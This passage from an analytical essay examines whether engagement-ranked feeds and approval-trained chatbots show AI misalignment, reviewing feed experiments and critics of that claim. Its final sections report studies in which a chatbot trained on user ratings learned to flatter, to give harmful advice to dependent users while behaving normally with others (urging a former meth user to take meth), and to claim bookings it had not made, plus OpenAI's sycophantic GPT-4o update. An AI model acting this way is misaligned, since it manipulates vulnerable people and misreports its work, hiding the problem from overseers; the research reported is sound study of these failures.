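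In an experiment with 727 people, the extension moved the flagged posts far down the feed for one group, which saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. That group ended the week feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts, and those who saw them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

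The estimates are rough. The plausible range for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it could be nearly nothing or almost twice the headline figure. Oddly, adding only 23 per cent more hostile posts did about as much as removing nearly all of them, though with ranges this wide the true effects may differ. The finding about engagement matters as much to the recommender example as the main result does. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. So exposure to hostility does seem to affect people, but in this sample, ranking posts by engagement would have tended to promote political posts in general, without favouring the hostile ones.

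Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the For You feed or the chronological one. Before the experiment, 24 per cent had been using the chronological feed, which users had to select themselves.

When people in that group switched to the algorithmic feed, their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't. Affective polarisation and party loyalty didn't change. When people who were already on the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one, their views didn't change.

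Gauthier and colleagues think this asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. People who were new to it began to follow conservative activists, and they would go on seeing those activists' posts after turning the algorithm off. If that is right, the Facebook experiments would have missed this effect, because they only took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years. But the finding rests on only about 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, about half of whom switched to the algorithm while the rest kept the chronological feed for comparison. All of them had earlier chosen to avoid the algorithm, and they may react differently from everyone else.

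The study gives better evidence than anything else here that a commercial feed can change opinions, but it is less clear that it supports the recommender example. People moved in one political direction, which isn't the same as moving towards an extreme, and the effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The researchers also couldn't tell why X favoured conservative posts. Such posts may have drawn more engagement, or the company's owner may have wanted them there, in which case the feed was working as intended.

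*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of the experiments. Jonathan Stray works at Russell's centre, and Smitha Milli and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also took part. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each of 9,386 American desktop users either the normal ranking of their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative added reliable news. Another promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and outrage.

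On average, the alternative rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own party. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

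Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day, and time on X rose by 19 seconds. If a platform maximised viewing time, outsiders couldn't increase it, so the rise on X is slight evidence that "maximise" is too strong a word in the proxy claim.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Change to what people saw | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations | Up to 30 minutes | None detected |
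| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, or added | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder, towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | More conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, but no more polarised |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | 3 months | None detected |
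| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

What the researchers changed seems to matter more than how long the study ran, since Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in a week and Guess and colleagues found none in three months. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds some untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes may cancel out. Moving only the hostile posts is a much cleaner test of whether hostility affects people, but a less direct test of what engagement ranking does, because no platform offers its usual feed without the hostility as the alternative.

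The results are also closer than "an effect" and "no effect" suggest. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, which is about the smallest change the Facebook experiments could have detected. Facebook's ranking might have had an effect of that size in 2020 without anyone detecting it.

Slow change is harder still to detect. If a feed raised polarisation by 0.1 standard deviations a year, it would add a full standard deviation in ten years, which would transform a country's politics. But three months without the feed would prevent an increase of only 0.025, which the experiment would probably miss. Averages can also hide large effects on a vulnerable minority. If a feed moved one user in a thousand by three standard deviations and didn't affect anyone else, the average would rise by 0.003, a tenth of what the Facebook experiments could detect.

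An experiment on individuals also misses anything that affects everybody at once. If politicians have learned that anger spreads on Facebook, they make angrier speeches, and people in both the treatment and control groups hear them, so the experiment finds no difference however much harm the platform has done. This may be the most important gap, since Harris's complaint about Facebook's 2018 formula was that it had rewarded European parties for their most divisive posts. Stray and colleagues expect that the effects they measured would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because friends would share hostile material less often and the people who make it would have less reason to. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Effects can also fade. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, hostile posts made people angrier while they were scrolling, but a survey afterward found no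 difference in their emotions.

These studies mostly describe systems that companies had already changed, often in response to critics. YouTube altered its recommendations before Chen and colleagues began observing viewers, and Facebook reduced the weight it gave reshares in 2020, the year of the election experiments. Twitter changed owners after the period most of its critics wrote about and before the first of these experiments on it. Researchers can no longer run a randomized experiment on earlier versions such as the Facebook of 2016.

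Some of the apparent conflict comes from confusing what people see with what they believe. Milli and colleagues asked users right after they read a tweet how it made them feel about the other side, whereas Guess and colleagues asked weeks into the experiment how users felt about the parties in general. Both results can be true if people see many angry posts, dislike them and soon forget them.

### What feeds show and what people come to believe

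The claim that feeds push people to extremes is partly right about what feeds show. Twitter's ranking showed people angrier and more partisan tweets than they would have seen from the accounts they chose to follow, and YouTube recommended more extreme material to accounts that were already far to the right. But after 2019, few YouTube viewers who hadn't sought out extremist channels followed a recommendation to one. In the experiments that measured beliefs, people's feelings towards a party changed by a couple of degrees, and views shifted modestly to the right on X. None of the experiments turned moderates into extremists. Whether YouTube did so before 2019 is unknown and will probably remain so, because no outside researcher was recording what it recommended to a representative group of viewers at the time.

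The claim that engagement ranking gives users a worse feed than they would choose has better support. This claim is about what feeds show, so it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs changing. The evidence is good for political posts on Twitter and X, where two teams using different methods found that the software promotes posts people say they don't want or value. It doesn't extend to feeds as a whole, because users slightly preferred Twitter's selection overall, and some of the rankings that academics designed for the public good made people's experience worse.

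Nobody has shown that the political damage is large. The experiments can't rule it out, for the reasons above, but a writer who asserts it needs evidence for it, not just gaps in the experiments. The measured effects on individuals are small, and linking them to the resurgence of fascism requires a series of untested assumptions about time and social influence. Nearly all of this research comes from the United States, and no one ran an experiment in Myanmar, where the case for serious harm is strongest.

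## Why do some writers reject the example?

Several people who object to the recommender example take AI risk seriously and don't want the case for it to rest on feeds. Their first complaint is about evidence, and they made it before researchers had published most of the large experiments on real feeds. Eevee (2020) posted *How strong is the evidence of unaligned AI systems causing harm?* on the effective altruism movement's online forum that July. People often argued that misaligned AI had already hurt users, but researchers disputed many of the cases. Eevee suspected that the Ledger of Harms, a list of studies kept by the Center for Humane Technology, favoured findings of harm. Eevee wanted a meta-analysis, a statistical summary that would also count studies that found no harm.

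Suppose researchers run 200 studies of harmless products, and one study in 40 finds harm by chance. A list that accepts only findings of harm will contain five studies that all agree, and its readers won't learn about the other 195.

A commenter called Buck replied that the evidence was at most slightly convincing. He added that the harms of current systems were not a good argument about the dangers of much more powerful ones. This second objection would still apply even if better studies answered the first.

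### Shah's doubts

Shah took his doctorate at the research centre Russell founded and then worked on AI safety at DeepMind, so he is not hostile to Russell's larger concern. In 2021 he checked the four links that Vendrov and Nixon had cited as evidence that feeds harmed relationships, thinking and politics. Two led to news articles, which he ignored on principle. The third was a paper about what users believe Facebook's algorithm does, and if anything it described people using Facebook to keep up relationships. According to the fourth, phones reduce people's ability to think, but Shah asked why anyone should blame feeds for that rather than, say, email. He was unsure whether there was a major problem with recommender systems.

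His rule about news is too strict for this subject. Outsiders know from leaked company documents published in the press that Facebook once counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. But he was right that the links didn't support the sentence they were attached to.

Shah was harsher about Harris's interview with Wiblin. Wiblin had suggested that WhatsApp, which has no adverts or recommender system, could serve as a control group. If it also had terrible effects, perhaps adverts and recommender systems weren't the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, said it was causing mass lynchings, and treated this as support for his case. The lynchings show that rumours can lead to killings without any ranking formula. A formula may still add to the harm, but Harris needed to explain what it adds.

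Shah also answered Harris's question about why YouTube would have cut its recommendations of conspiracy theories if there had been no problem. Shah said that critics had shouted at the companies and got the public to shout too, and that companies respond to that whether or not the complaint is sound. This seems right, in that the cut doesn't show the recommendations did harm. But it is good evidence that YouTube had been recommending conspiracy theories, because it couldn't have reduced those recommendations otherwise.

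A co-writer of the original post admitted reaching the same view of the evidence over the previous year and promised a correction, which appeared in October 2021. The co-writer still thought some changes, such as ranking posts by what users would think of them on reflection, would do good even if feeds weren't harming anyone.

Shah doubted this too. He thought that without a clear problem to fix, changing a system with billions of users could as easily do harm as good. A company might train a feed on thousands of considered judgements, and the feed might still recommend something dreadful that none of them covered. Or people might say they valued none of their frivolous viewing, get a more serious feed, and stop using it because it was no fun. Shah meant these as reasons to leave feeds alone, but the first failure is a standard problem in AI alignment, and Vendrov and Nixon had proposed feeds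 as a place to practise on such problems. He replied that anyone whose real aim was to align AGI should work on AGI directly.

In a related discussion, a commenter argued that social media companies had an obvious incentive to spend billions training systems to hold people's attention, and that this was reason enough for concern. Shah thought it was a reason to investigate, but not to conclude that anything was wrong. He said people also use plausible-sounding stories to support fears about vaccines and genetically modified food. Another commenter objected that one can worry about a danger without being sure it is real. Shah agreed, but said the obvious next step was to get more information. If that proved impossible or too expensive, he would lean towards worry.

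That exception matters here because the companies hold most of the data. Researchers have since published results from large experiments on Facebook and X, and the results fit Shah's position fairly well. The researchers found good evidence that ranking by engagement promotes political posts users don't want, but little evidence of large political effects.

Shah found a different explanation for political anger more convincing, though he hadn't studied it closely. People now see the worst behaviour of the other side out of hundreds of millions of people, where they once saw the worst out of thousands. If one person in 100,000 does something outrageous on a given day, someone who hears news of 1,000 people will learn of a case about every three months. A platform with 200 million users will have 2,000 cases a day. People can therefore see more outrageous behaviour even if nobody behaves any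 worse. But a feed still selects which of the 2,000 cases to show, so this explanation reduces the software's share of the blame without removing it.

He recommended one paper as a model of how to work on feeds without exaggerating. *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) concludes that social media doesn't seem to be a main cause of polarisation in whole countries, but that changing feeds could still help divided societies handle conflict better.

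### A different kind of machine

Shah's other objection would hold even if feeds had caused all the harm their critics claim. He thinks that the central worry in AI alignment is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, and that recommender systems don't do this.

The author replying to Shah called this "the real crux". Companies were training a small but growing share of recommender systems by reinforcement learning. These systems constantly faced new situations, unlike systems in the toy worlds where researchers usually studied alignment, and the author thought they could carry out complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of a goal. Shah asked how anyone knew they could do that. Most systems trained this way seemed to him to repeat what had worked in the past, with possible exceptions among the very largest, such as the programs that mastered Go and the video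 game StarCraft.

Companies' later publications mostly support Shah. The ranking system that YouTube described in 2024 takes later rewards into account, but it has little capacity to invent a strategy. Larger systems could be different, and reinforcement learning can produce manipulation by repeating what worked, as it did in the simulated feeds. So the example can show a system exploiting a badly chosen goal without understanding it, but it doesn't show an AI outwitting its makers.

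### Crying wolf

In his January 2020 review of *Human Compatible* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander praised Russell for making superintelligence sound normal. Bostrom's book on the subject had been full of outrageous scenarios, but Alexander could imagine his mother reading Russell's and nodding along. Russell did this by starting with problems readers had already heard about, such as social media algorithms and deepfakes, and then saying future AI would have the same kind of problem on a larger scale.

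Russell's use of present-day problems made Alexander nervous, because he thought the evidence for several of them was poor. On social media, he cited one study that found no increase in support for right-wing populism and others that found YouTube's current recommendations didn't radicalise people, though he had heard that older versions were worse. He thought only a careful reader would see that Russell knew most of the objections. That is generous to Russell's paragraph on social media feeds, which states as fact that the algorithm learns to change its users.

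Alexander warned that if people who raise alarms about AI fall for every panic, nobody may listen when it matters. He imagined people in 2040 dismissing AI scientists' fears about superintelligence because those scientists used to worry about deepfakes. He admitted that it sounded ridiculous for people who fear superintelligent robots to worry about being seen with people who fear fake videos. But he argued that a wild claim about the distant future can be easier to defend than a mild claim about the present that the evidence rules out. For example, he thought runaway global warming was more likely to boil the world in a hundred years than San Francisco was to reach 75 degrees Fahrenheit the next day, when the forecast was 59.

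How much a false alarm should lower a reader's trust in a writer depends on what the reader expected. Suppose a reader thinks a writer is equally likely to be careful, with 90 per cent of their warnings proving right, or careless, with only half proving right. The reader starts by giving any warning a 70 per cent chance of being right. That falls to 57 per cent after one false alarm and to 52 per cent after a second, which is close to the 50 per cent the reader would give a writer known to be careless.

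Alexander himself replied that the public doesn't keep track of who was wrong in this way. As far as he could see, the people who said there were weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had not lost any status. He decided that Russell's approach was probably "a brilliant rhetorical strategy with no downsides", but it still disgusted him.

Zack Davis, a reader, told Alexander in the first comment to trust that feeling. Alexander had treated honesty as a way for writers to keep their credibility. Davis pointed out that it also gives other people accurate information, which they can combine with what else they know to make their own decisions. He thought writers should report the evidence and arguments that had actually convinced them.

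Davis's argument is the stronger of the two, because it holds even if nobody ever disproves the exaggeration. If a legislator believes that feeds turn moderates into fascists and spends two years on a law about ranking formulas instead of something more useful, the exaggeration has done harm.

Under his rule, writers who would fear advanced AI just as much if feeds turned out to be harmless shouldn't present feeds as the reason for their fear, but they can still use feeds to explain what a proxy objective is. Alexander wondered whether Russell had no rhetorical strategy and was just describing how he had come to his views, as a sober researcher who started from ordinary problems. If so, Russell wasn't marketing, but he may still have claimed more about feeds than he could show.

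Neither objection counts against a modest version of the example, in which YouTube ranked videos by clicks, which encouraged misleading thumbnails, and had to change its formula. Writers who claim only this won't have to retract it later, but it won't frighten many people.

### Whose goals?

A third group of critics accepts that feeds do things their users would not want, but denies that this makes the feeds misaligned. The Netflix engineer who asked Vendrov and Nixon how anyone could measure alignment also suggested a partial answer. People would rather have Netflix's recommendations than random films, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Netflix also earns its money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so if people pay for what they want, a system that keeps them subscribed should provide it.

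Other commenters proposed stricter tests. One had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the commenter wanted. This commenter suggested asking whether users were better off with the system than without it. Another wanted systems to serve the goals people would endorse on reflection. Such a system might suggest going for a run to someone who had watched several videos about losing weight.

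The verdict on a feed can depend on which test is used. Suppose someone rates their evenings the next morning on a scale of 0 to 10. They would give 2 to an evening of random videos, 5 to one with the actual feed, 6 to one where they found something without a feed, and 8 to one with an ideal feed. The actual feed passes the engineer's test because it beats random videos, but it fails the other two because it falls short of both having no feed and having an ideal one. Companies could collect ratings like these, but the engineer warned that only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, because each app is a tiny part of their day and they don't want to work at improving it.

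In late 2025, members of an online forum discussed research from Michigan, Stanford and MIT which had found that X's feed favoured posts expressing stimulation and hedonism over posts expressing care for others. The person who began the discussion asked whether such a feed was misaligned, or aligned with a company that wants profit. If it was aligned with the company, perhaps alignment researchers had been too optimistic about what companies would do, or perhaps alignment had only ever meant making AI obey the company that owns it.

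Someone replied that capitalism might itself be a misaligned superhuman optimiser, much as Stross had argued about corporations. Unlike Stross, they added that capitalism has so far been limited by being made up of people, who have to be kept fed because it needs their work. If AI took over most of that work, there might be no economic reason to keep feeding them.

The view that feeds serve their owners has good support. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, says that maximising clicks, shares and views over the coming week, month or quarter suits companies that depend on advertising. Managers reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and investors reward companies for large audiences. The newsletter jasmi.news has a similar account of why ChatGPT began to flatter its users. People called this an alignment problem, but to the newsletter's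 writer it looked like a company making its product more engaging.

However, "the company" is made up of people who want different things. Facebook's extra notifications raised engagement only for a while, which would have suited a team whose bonus depended on that quarter's figures but not shareholders who planned to keep their shares. According to Stanford HAI's account of its researchers' findings about X, individual users are also conflicted, because they look for posts that match their values but react to posts that offend them.

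The same feed can therefore succeed by one group's standards and fail by another's.

| Case | Does it do what users want? | What the company wants? | What is good for society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube promotes misleading thumbnails | No | No, because viewers leave | Hardly matters |
| Facebook weakens its "bad for the world" model to keep people visiting | Unclear, since they objected to the posts but visited less without them | Yes | No, by users' own ratings |
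| A feed shows election misinformation to people who love it | Yes | Yes, until the bad publicity starts | No |
| Netflix suggests a crime show to someone who meant to watch a documentary | Depends on whether the intention or the choice counts | Yes, while the person keeps paying | Hardly matters |

Only the thumbnails are a clear case of a machine failing to do what its builders wanted. In the second and third cases, the builders mostly get what they want and other people are harmed. These cases are relevant to AI, because a powerful system that perfectly obeyed a selfish owner could also be a disaster. But they are evidence about the misuse of power, so a writer can't use them to support a warning that nobody will be able to control AI.

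Whether feeds already serve their owners also affects what to do about them. Vendrov and Nixon thought companies hadn't aligned their feeds mainly because the research was difficult and no single company would pay for work that benefited all of them. They compared it to AlexNet, the 2012 program that made deep learning popular for recognising images, which Google didn't fund, though it invested heavily once AlexNet had worked. If they were right, a good prototype might be enough to fix feeds. But if feeds already serve their owners, companies could ignore the prototype, just as Facebook set aside a working model because it led people to open the app less often. Shah had said he could see a special role for altruists only where a company's incentives differed from what was good for the world, which would include feeds if the critics who say feeds serve their owners are right.

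### Software and the people who use it

One reader of Alexander's review complained that surveillance, deepfakes and social media algorithms were human problems, not AI problems. People choose to use these sites, the reader wrote, knowing how the algorithms work and what they do. There is a better version of this complaint, but this one overstates what users know, because few people know how a site weights a reply against a like.

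Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a platform as a complex system. Traffic is the usual example of such a system. Adding a road can slow everyone down because drivers change their routes in response, and it would be silly to ask whether the road or the drivers caused the jam. Narayanan thinks people make this mistake when they argue about whether Twitter users are too negative or Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity. He notes that American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts got more attention, which comes from both the software and the audience.

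A small calculation shows why it can be impossible to divide the blame. Suppose 20 people see a post each time someone shares it, and 4 per cent of them share it in turn. Each share then leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the post dies out after about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 shares. The table shows what happens if the software shows each share to a fifth more people, if people become a fifth more willing to share, or both. (The numbers are invented.)

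| Change | People who see each share | Chance that each one shares | New shares per share | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4% | 0.80 | 5 |
| Software promotes the post | 24 | 4% | 0.96 | 25 |
| People become readier to share | 20 | 4.8% | 0.96 | 25 |
| Both | 24 | 4.8% | 1.15 | Keeps growing until it runs out of people |

Either change alone multiplies the total by five. Together they produce an outbreak that neither could produce alone, so the question of what percentage of it the software caused has no answer. In one of Narayanan's simulations, making people 10 per cent less likely to see a post barely affected its reach, but making them 20 per cent less likely cut it to a tenth.

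Narayanan also doubts that the software has any special insight into people. Companies employ psychologists, but mostly to design the apps. The ranking software only looks for patterns in behaviour, which is why advertisers show people pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the click as a success and has no record of everyone else's disgust. Even on TikTok, users engage with only a little over 5 per cent of what it recommends, because people "are just not that predictable". He thinks the software is much better at predicting what will appeal to large groups, and that this ability makes it both powerful and dangerous.

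He still calls many of the familiar problems of social media fairly direct results of ranking by engagement, and he thinks the practice is weakening science and journalism because it rewards work by standards that suit entertainment. He doesn't think a chronological feed would solve this, because there is too much to read and somebody has to choose an order. His account is a good reply both to people who blame only the users and to people who blame only the machine. It fits the proxy claim well, but is harder to reconcile with Harris's image of a supercomputer pointed at the brain.

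### Repeating the sales pitch

The example may also flatter the companies, which gives critics of technology another reason to dislike it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but responds with alarm instead of excitement. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the word to warnings about AI as well. The recommender example would count as criti-hype in two ways, because writers who use it credit feeds with power over the mind and then use them to promote the idea that AI is powerful.

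Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights campaigner, has argued for years that critics overstate technology companies' power to control minds. In *Zuck's Empire of Oily Rags*, Doctorow (2018) described Facebook as a tool for finding people with unusual characteristics and wrote that it "isn't a mind-control ray". He pointed out that Goebbels and Mao had created angry mobs without it. In 2020 he published a short book replying to Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In his summary of the book (Boing Boing, 2020), he argued that her view gives the companies far too much credit and that the real problem is monopoly. In a talk hosted by EFF (2020), he called the mind-control charge a backhanded compliment because it casts the companies as evil geniuses, when he would rather call them mediocre monopolists.

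Pluralistic's *The Persuaders (how minds really change)*, a post from October 2022, makes a good argument about evidence. Critics accuse tech companies of lying about their data, their taxes and their workers, then believe them when they tell advertisers that they can persuade anyone of anything. Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, from April 2022, reports that Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online adverts and saw no drop in sales. It also reports that 44 per cent of the people who saw the first banner advert clicked on it, a rate that nobody gets now because people grow used to new tricks.

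Doctorow also discusses an experiment in which Facebook encouraged 61 million users to vote. He says it produced 280,000 extra votes, an effect he puts at 0.39 per cent and dismisses as too small to decide an election. In fact, 280,000 is 0.46 per cent of 61 million, or about five voters in a precinct of 1,100. He is wrong that American elections are never that close, since Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point. Still, encouraging everyone to vote helps both sides, so a company could swing a close state this way only by sending the message mainly to one party's supporters.

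Most of these cases concern adverts or a single message, and the recommender example doesn't depend on either being effective. A feed can keep people scrolling even if its adverts sell little. A claim can also be true even if a company would profit from people believing it, just as a missile manufacturer gains when critics call its missiles deadly. Doctorow's argument most weakens the preference-change claim, which people have often supported with companies' boasts and critics' fears instead of measurements. It barely weakens the proxy claim, which is based on published formulas and on failures that the companies reluctantly admitted.

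Doctorow's own explanation is that the companies find people rather than convert them. Someone with an unpopular belief, such as that black lives matter or that Jews are plotting to replace white people, can find others who share it, and swindlers can find people who are frightened. Doctorow attributes the fear to regulators who failed people, such as those who let the Sackler family's company sell OxyContin as non-addictive. People who have learned that the official process is corrupt look for another way to decide what is true.

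This fits the finding that subscribers to extremist channels account for most views of extremist videos on YouTube. But recommender systems also find audiences for content. Facebook, for example, suggested anti-vaccine groups to Renée DiResta, who hadn't asked for them. If enough such suggestions reach people who are ready to accept them, feeds could do a lot of harm without changing anybody's preferences.

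The security expert Bruce Schneier replied briefly to the book in Schneier on Security's *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He blamed both surveillance and monopoly. Doctorow has not softened his position. He published an essay titled *Mark Zuckerberg announces mind-control ray (again)*, which usonian (2025) reposted the next day. The disagreement matters most for the remedy. Breaking Facebook into five companies would give users somewhere else to go, but each of the five could still rank posts by the same formula.

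## Does the argument apply to chatbots trained on user approval?

Critics who warned about feeds now make a similar argument about chatbots. Harris's phrase "baby AI" is one version of it. In the podcast episode *Chatbots Are Repeating Social Media's Harms* (Marx, 2025), a technology reporter discusses how AI companies pursue engagement as social media companies did. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, said in The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) that big companies had learned from social media but were now exposing users to something "much more powerful".

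The comparison between chatbots and recommender systems depends on how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text. The company then scores its replies to prompts and adjusts it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores have mostly come from paid raters or from software that imitates them. Companies can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users leave, which cost nothing to collect. A thumbs-up is a proxy objective, just as a click is, because people can approve of a reply that is false or bad for them.

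A feed can only show posts that other people have written. If nobody has posted an argument that would persuade a particular recovering addict to take drugs, the feed can't show him one, but a chatbot can write one using what he has just said about himself.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training chatbots on user feedback can produce. Two of the team, Carroll and Dragan, had previously worked on simulated feeds. The team expected companies to train chatbots much as they already trained feeds, because the commercial incentives were similar.

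The team started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the team treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both groups. The team ran the experiment in four settings.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
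|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool always failed | Claim to have made the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Later conversation with a user who had tried something harmful and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it |
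| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

Harmful behaviour increased in all four settings within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, a former methamphetamine user called Pedro says he is too tired to work. The trained chatbot tells him he needs "a small hit of meth to get through this week".

At first every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded this behaviour. The team then made most of the therapy users independent people who preferred sensible advice, leaving a minority who depended on the chatbot and wanted its approval. Even when that minority was only 2 per cent, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character. It gave them harmful replies and treated everyone else much as it had before training.

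A small calculation shows why the minority's size matters so little. Suppose a harmful reply gets a 9 from dependent users and a 2 from the rest, while a sensible reply gets a 4 and an 8. (The numbers are invented.) If 2 per cent of users are dependent, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sensible replies to everyone | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
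| Harmful replies to dependent users only | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

The third policy scores highest whatever the minority's size, provided the chatbot can tell the users apart. It leads by only a tenth of a point, so a company watching the average would see a slight improvement. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, harmful replies would raise the average score only when more than about 55 per cent of users were dependent.

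The chatbot could learn to target gullible users without being told who they were. In one variant, the only clue was a favourite colour, and the chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward harmful replies and users who liked blue would not. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with dependent users and 20 per cent of those with the others. The team's online summary, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, suggests that the number of such users in the training data matters, not their share. Even if only one in 10,000 users were gullible, a service with a billion users would have 100,000 of them.

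The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage people from making them. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll gives the example of a user who wants tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot warns the user that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, because they don't simulate the users whom the chatbot has learned to target.

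These results have the same limit as the simulated feeds, because Williams and colleagues decided what the users would reward. They also call parts of their set-up unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works. They argue that it's enough if a small minority of real people would give such ratings, which seems plausible.

The experiment also gives little support to the preference-change claim. Most of the simulated users wanted the same things before and after the conversation, and the chatbot found bad ways to please them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "gaming" feedback, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people. The advice setting comes closest to Russell's mechanism, because an early reply changes what the user does and so raises later ratings. But that setting covers only two replies, and when the team tried up to ten, training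 became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

### What real users reward

Meta has run a milder version of the experiment on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of its chatbot's replies would get a heart, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then rewarded the chatbot for replies that the model predicted would get hearts, as well as for helpfulness and safety. Hearts from live users rose by 9.7 per cent when the new reward had a small weight and by 28 per cent when it had a larger one, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

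The chatbot became more bubbly. When hearts had too much weight in training, it also started adding endings like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. The predictor of hearts also gave proper refusals lower scores, since people seldom leave a heart after being refused. This is a clear case of a proxy going wrong, but the result is much less harmful than recommending methamphetamine.

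It also suggests that training on approval won't always produce the same behaviour as training on time spent. If users tend to give a heart when a chatbot says goodbye, training on hearts encourages it to end conversations, whereas training on time spent encourages it to prolong them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

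The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI assessed it separately, but the company thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Even a small weight on predicted approval can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering reply has the higher total once approval counts for more than a quarter as much as the main reward.

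OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

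On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*.

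This is better evidence for the proxy claim than most of the stories about feeds. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, prohibited sycophancy, so the update failed by the company's own standard. It also shows a weakness in Pinker's faith in testing, because the problem counted as a success in the user test. But LeCun could cite it too, since OpenAI reversed the change within days. OpenAI also said only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and did not estimate by how much.

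Unlike the simulated therapist's behavior, the flattery was visible to almost anyone who opened the app, which is probably why OpenAI caught it so quickly. Carroll told The Washington Post that if a chatbot misbehaved only with a small fraction of users, nobody outside the company could detect it.

### How sycophantic are chatbots in 2026?

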